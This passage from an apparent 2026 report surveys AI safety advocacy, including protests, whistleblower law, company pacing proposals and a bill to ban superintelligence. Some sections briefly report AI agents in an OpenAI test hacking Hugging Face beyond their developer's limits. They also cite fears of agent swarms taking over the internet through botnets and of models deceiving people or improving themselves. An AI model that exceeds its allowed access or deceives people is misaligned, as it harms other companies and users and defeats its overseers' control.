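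The Index is most useful as a record of what companies promised and later changed. It shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Readers can check this against the companies' documents without trusting anyone's grades. Reputational pressure seems to have limits, since the companies retreated while FLI was grading them. FLI's Max Tegmark told Axios that the Index was already influencing discussions inside companies, and pointed out that more of them now answer the survey, though that requires much less of them than keeping a promise to pause.

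Few others do this work continuously. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks. But when the Index came out, AI Lab Watch, a detailed tracker by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had not been updated since September 2025.

### When complaints lead to action

Companies have sometimes backed down quickly. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy within days and released most former employees from it. The documents were hard to dispute, the problem was easy to fix, and OpenAI was competing hard for staff at the time.

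Officials have been harder to persuade. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked California Attorney General Bonta to reopen OpenAI's restructuring deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It also asked him to investigate OpenAI executives' ties to Cerebras, a chipmaker that had signed a contract with the company. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that the coalition had already made several such requests since 2025. The restructuring deal was still in place on its first anniversary.

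Bonta sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards. The suit was brought under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, so Bonta didn't need the restructuring deal to file it. But he named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the corporation it is supposed to oversee. Delaware has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the hack (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

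A broader inquiry began before the hack became public. In June 2026, days after OpenAI confidentially filed to go public, news emerged that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its user safety, data practices and protection of children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating. Lawsuits by bereaved families had already drawn attention to the same issues, and it is unclear whether any watchdog's complaint influenced the decision to investigate.

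### Protecting people who speak out

Watchdogs depend on insiders because much of the evidence is private. An employee who reports a danger may lose their job. Existing laws often protect only people who report a crime or a violation, and much of what AI companies do is risky but legal.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security vulnerability or violation in good faith, even if they can't prove that anyone broke the law, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers whose employers retaliated could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

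The bill would protect many more people than California's SB 53, which covers only safety staff. Illinois's law also protects whistleblowers.

Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written in support of the bill to the committee in charge of it. AIWI, an organization that helps AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to go further by banning confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements that discourage reporting, and by protecting people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. A written policy may not be enough. The Index's experts, for example, thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

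The bill has sponsors from both parties, including the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but the committee had taken no action on it by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. AI employees who spoke out that summer therefore did so without its protection.

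## Marches, hunger strikes and civil disobedience

A protester needs no lawyer, inside information or access to a minister. Organizers hope that a protest will get into the news, recruit new members, and show officials that some voters care enough to turn out. The last aim matters a great deal for AI because polls show broad support for regulation but little urgency. Headcounts are the usual measure of success, but they only partly reflect these aims, since one person on hunger strike can get more coverage than a hundred people on a march.

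### PauseAI's first three years

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. That month five people protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Joseph Miller, who directs the British chapter, says in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only he and the organizer came to the chapter's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office.

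PauseAI timed many early protests to coincide with international summits. Before the Bletchley summit, it planned demonstrations in seven places in six countries, according to *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever*. Before the Seoul summit in May 2024, members protested in 13 countries. This made the movement look international but spread its few members thinly. PauseAI's event page for a London protest in November 2024 lists ten attendees. The page for PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty*, from the Capitol to the State Department, lists seven. Event pages miss people who turn up without registering, but reporters also saw small crowds. About 20 members met in Parliament Square in February 2025, according to Jones's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*.

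PauseAI is now a federation whose national chapters are expected to raise their own money, after some initial funding from the global organization. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run. PauseAI does not allow members to do anything illegal, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

Members do more than protest. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a conference where they made signs, trained in lobbying, met officials and then demonstrated. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter from more than 60 British politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A few months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, as PauseAI UK thinks, but the timing alone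 doesn't prove it.

### Blockades and hunger strikes

Some activists found PauseAI too cautious. Stop AI, formed in 2024, practices civil disobedience. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police arrested several of them. Blocking an office doesn't stop a model from training in a distant data center, but an arrest gets a small group into the news, and a trial can bring more coverage. Stop AI presented its members' trial as a chance for an ordinary jury to consider whether AI threatens humanity with extinction. In November 2025 the public defender's office served Sam Altman with a subpoena for the case while he was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr.

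A few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike in 2025. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI fasted outside Anthropic's offices for about a month. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He told Transformer that he had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He thought activists put pressure on a company by coming every day and "actually being annoying".

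Climate activists have mostly used hunger strikes against governments, which answer to voters. The AI strikers targeted companies, which don't, and no company stopped its work. Trazzi, however, had asked only that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models if his competitors did the same. By February 2026 Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle, according to PauseAI (2026). Reporters and other campaigners had been asking company heads the same question, so the strike was at most partly responsible. The statement also committed him to very little while his competitors carried on.

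### The marches of 2026

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, led a march from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. According to PauseAI UK, the two groups brought about equal numbers. Pull the Plug campaigns on AI's existing harms, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that people with very different concerns had all concluded "slow down". The combination of causes left one first-time protester, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI, with mixed feelings (*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, 2026).

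Trazzi then helped organize Stop the AI Race, a series of marches in San Francisco. The campaign asks the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same. The novelist Robin Sloan joined the July march because of that demand. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he would have stayed away from a general protest against AI, but liked a request that companies could meet.

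Anthropic has come close to meeting it. Sloan quotes a post in which the company's research institute says it expects that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That condition is hard to meet because the systems needed to check on competitors don't exist yet.

Almost everyone at Stop the AI Race's spring march knew someone else who was going, and leaflets and posters brought in hardly anybody, according to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an account by one of the speakers. The speaker compares recruiting marchers to getting people to see your band at a local bar.

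In September 2026, after Coxon left the AI industry with a public warning and reports spread of AI agents hacking companies, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, according to Foot. But that same week, only about two dozen people attended a Stop the AI Race rally outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026).

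Crowds grew later in the fall. In October, protesters across the country called for a freeze on rapid AI development, and some rallied at OpenAI's headquarters (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026)). When Anthropic went public in November, protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026)).

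The largest AI safety protest so far appears to be a PauseAI rally on November 21, which PauseAI described as its largest. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, puts attendance at around 1,000.

Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion marched to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Many of the marchers came to protest about other issues. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026) describes 35 people who traveled by coach from north Devon to oppose a data center near their town.

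| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| Spring | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About 150 | *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* |
| July 11 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | "Low hundreds" | Sloan |
| September 17 | Stop the AI Race, outside Dreamforce | About two dozen | Torrez |
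| November | Anthropic's stock market debut, San Francisco | More than 100 | IBTimes UK |
| November 21 | PauseAI rally for a moratorium | Around 1,000 | Mills |
| December 5 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | Royle |

PauseAI UK believes that attendance at its protests doubles roughly every seven months. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes an imagined march of a million people in Westminster that forces the prime minister to open negotiations on a pause. At that doubling rate, a movement that can bring out 1,000 people in late 2026 would need almost six years to reach a million. PauseAI UK expects a serious AI accident to speed up growth, and the September surge makes that plausible. But the trend is based on a handful of protests, and early growth from two people to a few hundred is weak evidence that a group can reach people its members don't already know.

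### A march on Washington that hasn't happened

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The organizers will set a date only once 100,000 people have pledged. A small march can "send the wrong message", according to the site's *March to Stop Superintelligence* page.

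The march has not taken place. At the end of May 2026, the page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target, and another 1,896 people had asked for updates.

The wording may have put some sympathizers off. One commenter on *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March* broadly agreed with the demand but objected to statements beginning "We believe", including the claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques. The conditional pledge spares the organizers an embarrassing turnout, but if most marchers come because a friend is going, it also prevents the small marches through which a movement finds people for a large one.

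### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared an attack by Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. One of the group's leaders said Kirchner had punched him in a dispute about the organization. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared days later. The group warned OpenAI and the police that he might be dangerous. No attack came, and he was still missing in July 2026. Stop AI and PauseAI publicly condemned violence.

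In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. He had posted in PauseAI's public online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no role in the organization.

Some supporters of the AI industry blamed people who warn of extinction for inspiring the violence. A person who believes a company is about to kill everyone may feel justified in attacking it, and a movement that recruits strangers online can't choose who hears its message. But the same reasoning would rule out any public warning about a grave danger, including the ones that heads of AI companies have signed. Groups can control whether they forbid violence and report threats, and Stop AI did report a threat in Kirchner's case.

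Opponents ridicule peaceful protests too. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) mocked the September marches as small and staged.

### The radical flank effect

Confrontational activists can help or harm the moderates in their own movement. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Disruption may draw more attention to an issue and make moderates look reasonable by comparison, but it can also disgust people enough to turn them against the whole movement.

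Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which mostly studies climate protest, gives the example of Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group itself said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with drawing much more attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy, according to Transformer.

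That sequence of events does not establish causation, and high energy prices would have put insulation on the agenda sooner or later. Social Change Lab has better evidence from November 2022, when Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. It surveyed the same group of about 1,400 people before and after. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to identify with Friends of the Earth. The effect is small but in the direction the theory predicts.

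AI has one condition for a similar effect, since moderate groups already have bills ready for any legislator whose interest a protest awakens. In other ways the comparison is weak:

- Few people object to warmer homes, so a driver stuck behind a roadblock could resent Insulate Britain and still like its demand. A permanent ban on superintelligence is a much bigger request, and people may reject it along with the tactics.
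- Friends of the Earth was half a century old in 2022, and the public could easily tell it from Just Stop Oil. PauseAI and Stop AI are new, have similar names and want similar things.
- Insulate Britain held up thousands of drivers. Stop AI's blockades inconvenienced one company's staff, which is probably too little to produce much of an effect either way.

None of this evidence supports violence. Rogers warns that violent acts can taint an entire movement.

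### Should there be a mass movement at all?

In a September 2025 essay that Transformer quotes, Anton Leicht argued that a popular AI safety movement would probably be "captured by reductive overtones" and end up promoting unworkable or misguided policies. AI safety is a technical subject, and popular slogans may have little to do with the rules that would reduce the danger. He also thinks serious organizations would suffer from "association with perceived crackpot protesters". Much of these organizations' influence depends on officials regarding them as sober experts.

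Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, agrees with the first point. He told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstand the situation, and cited the dispute over how much water data centers use.

A related worry is that more skillful politicians or companies could take over the movement's support. If the public demanded a treaty, for example, AI companies might offer to police themselves and win an exemption for their own "safety research". That would give them a monopoly on the work the treaty was supposed to stop.

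PauseAI's own experience partly supports these critics. A founding director of its Australian chapter estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances against AI. The chapter still tries to keep its message to politicians focused on extinction.

PauseAI replies that it was designed to resist capture. Its one demand is in its name, which makes the demand hard to water down. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says his group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they support its proposed solutions. He also wants to keep the cause bipartisan, because he saw American climate politics become polarized. On capture by companies, PauseAI describes an Australian volunteer who proposed ethical investment guidelines that would consider AI risk. Within minutes, a member of another chapter who had experience with climate campaigns warned that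 companies could use such a scheme for greenwashing.

Making a single demand does more to protect PauseAI's policy than the wider debate, because journalists and politicians choose which protesters represent the movement. At a joint march, they can choose the one with the crudest placard.

Other supporters of a mass movement argue that almost nobody has tried to build one. Until recently PauseAI was one of very few AI safety organizations doing street activism, while research institutes and university groups multiplied. These supporters also argue that moderation has achieved less than its advocates promised. SB 1047 was a fairly modest bill, and companies still fought it until Newsom vetoed it. If even modest rules meet such resistance, the supporters say, the movement needs enough public pressure to make stronger ones politically possible. They also think that clumsy but peaceful protests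 mostly go unnoticed and do little harm.

Either side can cite the bill's history. Its sponsors got SB 53 passed a year later without a mass movement, but that law has the kind of gaps that advocates of public pressure complain about.

Rogers thinks experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. She sees the lack of a common goal as the obstacle instead. The climate movement, which includes everyone from shareholders to saboteurs, stays united because they all want to limit warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbors of data centers and people who fear superintelligence share no comparable goal. She suggests that these groups meet regularly to look for one.

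Miller takes encouragement from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support and defeated a powerful economic interest. But many PauseAI marchers think they have far less time than that campaign took. Campaigners founded their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade 20 years later, and ending slavery itself took about three decades more.

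## AI incidents and calls for a slowdown in 2026

The campaign against slavery lasted decades, but an alarming event can change officials' plans within weeks. Political scientists call the short period after such an event a policy window. When reporters ask ministers and legislators what they will do, the officials need an answer before anyone can draft a new law, so they turn to existing proposals. The window closes when attention shifts to other news or an election, or when opponents regroup.

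Groups that want to use a policy window therefore do most of their work before it opens. They draft bills, find sponsors and line up experts who can brief a legislator at short notice. When something goes wrong, they argue that their proposal would have prevented or revealed it. But they can't choose the event, and companies and governments have proposals ready too.

An existing law helped California respond during the alarm about AI in September 2026. Governor Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Congress had no such law to speed up. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that experts feared Congress's chance to regulate was closing fast as the midterms approached.

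### Withdrawn models, a hack and a resignation

The year's most forceful government action came before that alarm. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration says it doesn't want to license AI, and its June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But an October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the resulting system as licensing in practice.

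Safety campaigners had long wanted a government to be able to hold back a dangerous model, and SB 1047 would have given California that power. They can't claim much credit for the department's action in June, because it used export law rather than one of their bills. The administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell what a model must do to pass or whose advice officials took.

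In July, agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Campaigners had no part in this event either. People who warned about loss of control had mostly relied on forecasts and laboratory tests, but now they could cite agents that had gone beyond their developer's limits and harmed another company. Wiener could also cite SB 1047, the bill he had written two years earlier.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he was a leading researcher, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He told the BBC that unless AI development slowed down there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". Nobody can check such a forecast the way investigators could examine the hack. But because Coxon had given up his job, his warning was harder to dismiss as marketing. PauseAI's British chapter had a campaign ready for the people he alarmed.

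### Company chiefs ask to slow down

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he had changed his mind over the previous few months. He had believed companies could manage the risks by investing in safety while they kept building, but now he thought safety work needed time to catch up, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

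The Hugging Face hack also prompted the essay, according to a commentary with the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026). Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

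His plan has three parts, which Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, describes:

- Outside evaluators would work inside frontier companies permanently, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this.
- Frontier companies would coordinate with one another, with help from the United States and other democratic governments, which would also regulate them.
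- Those governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei admits that this would be difficult.

A company can take the first step alone, but having evaluators watch a training run doesn't slow it down. A slowdown depends on the other two steps, which need governments.

| Who | Position on a coordinated slowdown | What he wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For, though he says pacing doesn't mean stopping | More cooperation between companies; OpenAI also supports mandatory national safety requirements |
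| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For the direction; details need work | A standards body, probably paid for by industry, like the one that oversees US brokers |
| Elon Musk, xAI | For: "Dario is right" | Competitors check one another's new models for a week or two |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | A say for more countries and fields, so that a handful of companies don't control it |
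| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each company sets its own pace, since liability already makes it careful |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | Market forces, with no new laws |
| President Trump | Against | To stay ahead of China |

Trump told reporters that "very negative forces" were behind the growing opposition to AI. China's foreign ministry accused the AI companies of fearmongering. Amodei had made that accusation easier to make by writing that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. His plan needs China's cooperation but also presents its government as a threat. Former president Barack Obama and Kamala Harris called for public oversight, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

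Altman and Amodei were now making a milder version of FLI's 2023 request for a pause. Campaigners had also spent years asking for outside testing, so they can fairly claim to have contributed some of the ideas. Their claim to have caused the change is weaker, because the hack, the speed of progress and a colleague's resignation gave the companies more immediate reasons. OpenAI had published its own call for national rules days before Amodei's essay.

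Many critics suspected the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asks why anyone should let the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, with a claimed potential market of $30 trillion.

Others went further and called the warnings a plot to raise share prices, distract from present harms or win rules that would shut out smaller competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that academics are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them without company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Alexander adds that company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence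 that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't answer Karpf, because a sincere executive can still favor rules that suit their company.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

FLI's Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation, was in session in Washington three days after Amodei's essay appeared. Senator Bernie Sanders spoke there on September 15, and Steve Bannon apparently attended. The next day Sanders brought AI experts to brief senators, and twenty organizations sent Senate leaders their minimum terms for a federal law. FLI must have planned the conference before the essay appeared, since three days is too short to organize a national event, but Coxon and Amodei had helped create an audience for it.

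Sanders used the same days to announce a bill, which he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23. According to their official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

- ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence;
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules;
- create a cabinet-level agency, with a board of expert advisers, to monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence;
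- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban, through agreements and tools such as export controls.

The agency would be called the Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to send it their plans before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

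The ban is broader than its name suggests, since it covers any system that meets either of the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

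Matching people is a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and a regulator could argue that some existing models already meet it. The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Current models can already deceive people, so the scope of the ban would depend greatly on how the department interpreted that phrase. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he speaks hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

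Campaigners supplied the bill's central idea, a ban. FLI had gathered signatures for a conditional ban a year earlier, but the bill's ban is permanent, which is closer to what Stop AI wants. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

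But the bill also divided the safety groups. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier, he had asked for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, who was on a state visit to Washington when the bill came out. By November the Alliance had joined other nonprofits in a lawsuit to freeze new models, so it can't have objected to halting development as such.

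Casar and Sanders's bill had almost no chance in the Republican Congress of 2026, and it will lapse in January. The new Democratic majorities improve the chances of some kind of AI law more than they improve the chances of this bill. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Casar had said Democrats would summon the heads of AI companies if they won the House. They can hold hearings without the president's signature, but a ban would need it, and the day before the bill was published Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

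### The White House Accord, the Paris Call and the UN appeal

A week after that speech, on September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (meaning AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments. The government's Super Intelligence Force first met in October. It commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and control over models, and had an official start setting up a way to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

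The White House announced deadlines for the accord on December 3. It said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before those standards exist.

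Campaigners' bills had included auditors and incident reports since 2024, and Illinois had made audits compulsory in July. But the groups had asked for binding standards in their September letter, and the accord is voluntary. The companies may have had as much influence on it as the campaigners, since two of them had already promised to give evaluators access. Amodei had also asked for much more than the accord contains. Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected a coordinated slowdown, yet Meta and Nvidia accepted the accord's December deadlines.

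Other governments produced a weaker text. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Campaigners had reservations, and The Next Web headlined its report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

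Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His appeal is not binding. PauseAI and ControlAI also want an international agreement, but Guterres had spoken about the dangers of AI for years and probably did not need their prompting.

Amodei returned to the subject in November with principles for legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build and how well governments oversee them. His five principles, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, examines one by one, are:

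1. risk assessments;
2. testing and audits;
3. evaluators with the same access as employees;
4. a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. pacing the frontier as a whole.

The fourth proposal is the most striking to come from a company, though campaigners made it first. Jaan Tallinn lists speed limits among his priorities, and the protesters at Anthropic's stock market debut wanted an outright ban.

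### Should a cautious company stop alone?

Once company heads were willing to discuss slowing down, advocates had to decide what to ask of them. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes two answers: persuade developers to stop making AI more capable, or make sure that the developers who seem most responsible stay ahead.

Scott Alexander, whose blog has many readers in the AI safety movement, argued against the first in *Against SURA*, a post on the forum LessWrong. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under the definition by Alexander that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, AI companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their worried employees, including those who work on safety, should quit, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI even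 if others, such as China, continue.

Alexander compares two broad plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he prefers and thinks advocates should keep seeking. But he thinks it will probably fail, and he wants the world to have a reasonable chance of surviving if it does. He calls everything else Plan C. In its main version, cautious companies build as large a lead as they can and agree to pause among themselves when AI is about to become truly dangerous. They then use the pause to make one system as safe as possible, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

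Plan C therefore depends on cautious companies being ahead and on the people who work there. If those companies stopped now, or their most worried staff resigned, someone else would take the lead. Alexander believes SURA wouldn't even make a global pause more likely.

Decker (2026) supports him with an economic argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Delays and close monitoring cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, companies behind them would catch up, and the closer race would push everyone to take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are his own. Anthropic made a similar point in a statement that Downes quotes, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation the world needs.

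Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, answered that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of pause. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) proposes that one frontier company halt its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. The company would move the affected staff to safety research and products. If its rivals did not pause in response, it would resume training.

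He gives two reasons to begin with one company. First, the company can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and refine it with others later. Second, a promise to pause if everyone else does may not be easier to obtain, because keeping it would require the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies rarely do.

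| Approach | Who moves first | If rivals carry on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global pause (Plan A) | Governments together | The pause fails | Trump opposes it and Beijing distrusts the companies calling for it |
| Promise to pause if others do | Nobody | The company carries on too | Each company needs proof of what the others are doing |
| Conditional unilateral pause (Irving) | One company | The company resumes training | It loses part of its lead |
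| SURA, as Alexander defines it | One company, employee or country | The pause continues | Less careful developers take the lead |
| Cautious companies stay ahead (Plan C) | Cautious companies, by racing | They release their system just before rivals catch up | They must recognize the dangerous moment and stop in time |

Irving's version answers much of Alexander's objection, because a company that can resume has not given up the race. But it is hard to decide how long the pause should last. A few weeks might persuade nobody, though the company would lose little ground, and a pause long enough for governments and competitors to respond could use up most of a small lead. Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on how likely others are to follow, and the September responses were mixed. Altman, Hassabis and Musk might at least feel pressure to join in, but Zuckerberg and Huang had already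 refused.

Other critics object to Plan C on moral grounds. Vitalik Buterin, whose gift gave FLI its endowment, argues that a good rule of conduct should still work if everyone followed it. Developers in many countries think they are the responsible ones. If each concludes that it must therefore build powerful AI first, they create the race they all say they fear. He concludes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is functionally the same as openly nationalist calls for America to win, despite its more careful tone.

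Alexander replied that failing to reach an agreement doesn't oblige the better side to surrender. He opposes war, for example, but wouldn't tell Ukraine to lay down its arms. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one country to disarm while its enemies stayed armed. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow Mexico's government and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that defeated the cartels would hardly reward the militia.

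The two sets of analogies differ on whether the cautious company is itself a danger. Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to destroy Ukraine by fighting, but a company that expects superintelligence might kill everyone could cause that by building it first. Alexander's comparison therefore works best for people who think careful developers have a good chance of controlling what they build, since those who think no developer could control it have little reason to care who is ahead.

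Much of the evidence on whether Plan C would work is discouraging. The plan relies on cautious companies to pause under great pressure, and FLI's Safety Index shows that leading companies have already retreated from pledges to do so. Irwin and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated in November that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work. That may extend Anthropic's lead, but it also leaves everyone less time to make advanced AI safe.

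The outlook for Plan A is hardly better, which is why Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is his warning that the plan will probably fail. But Mowshowitz doubts that advocates must choose, because a resignation can draw public attention to the danger and still leave plenty of capable people at the company. Coxon's case is a favorable example. Heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown within days of his warning, though the Hugging Face hack had already made them nervous.

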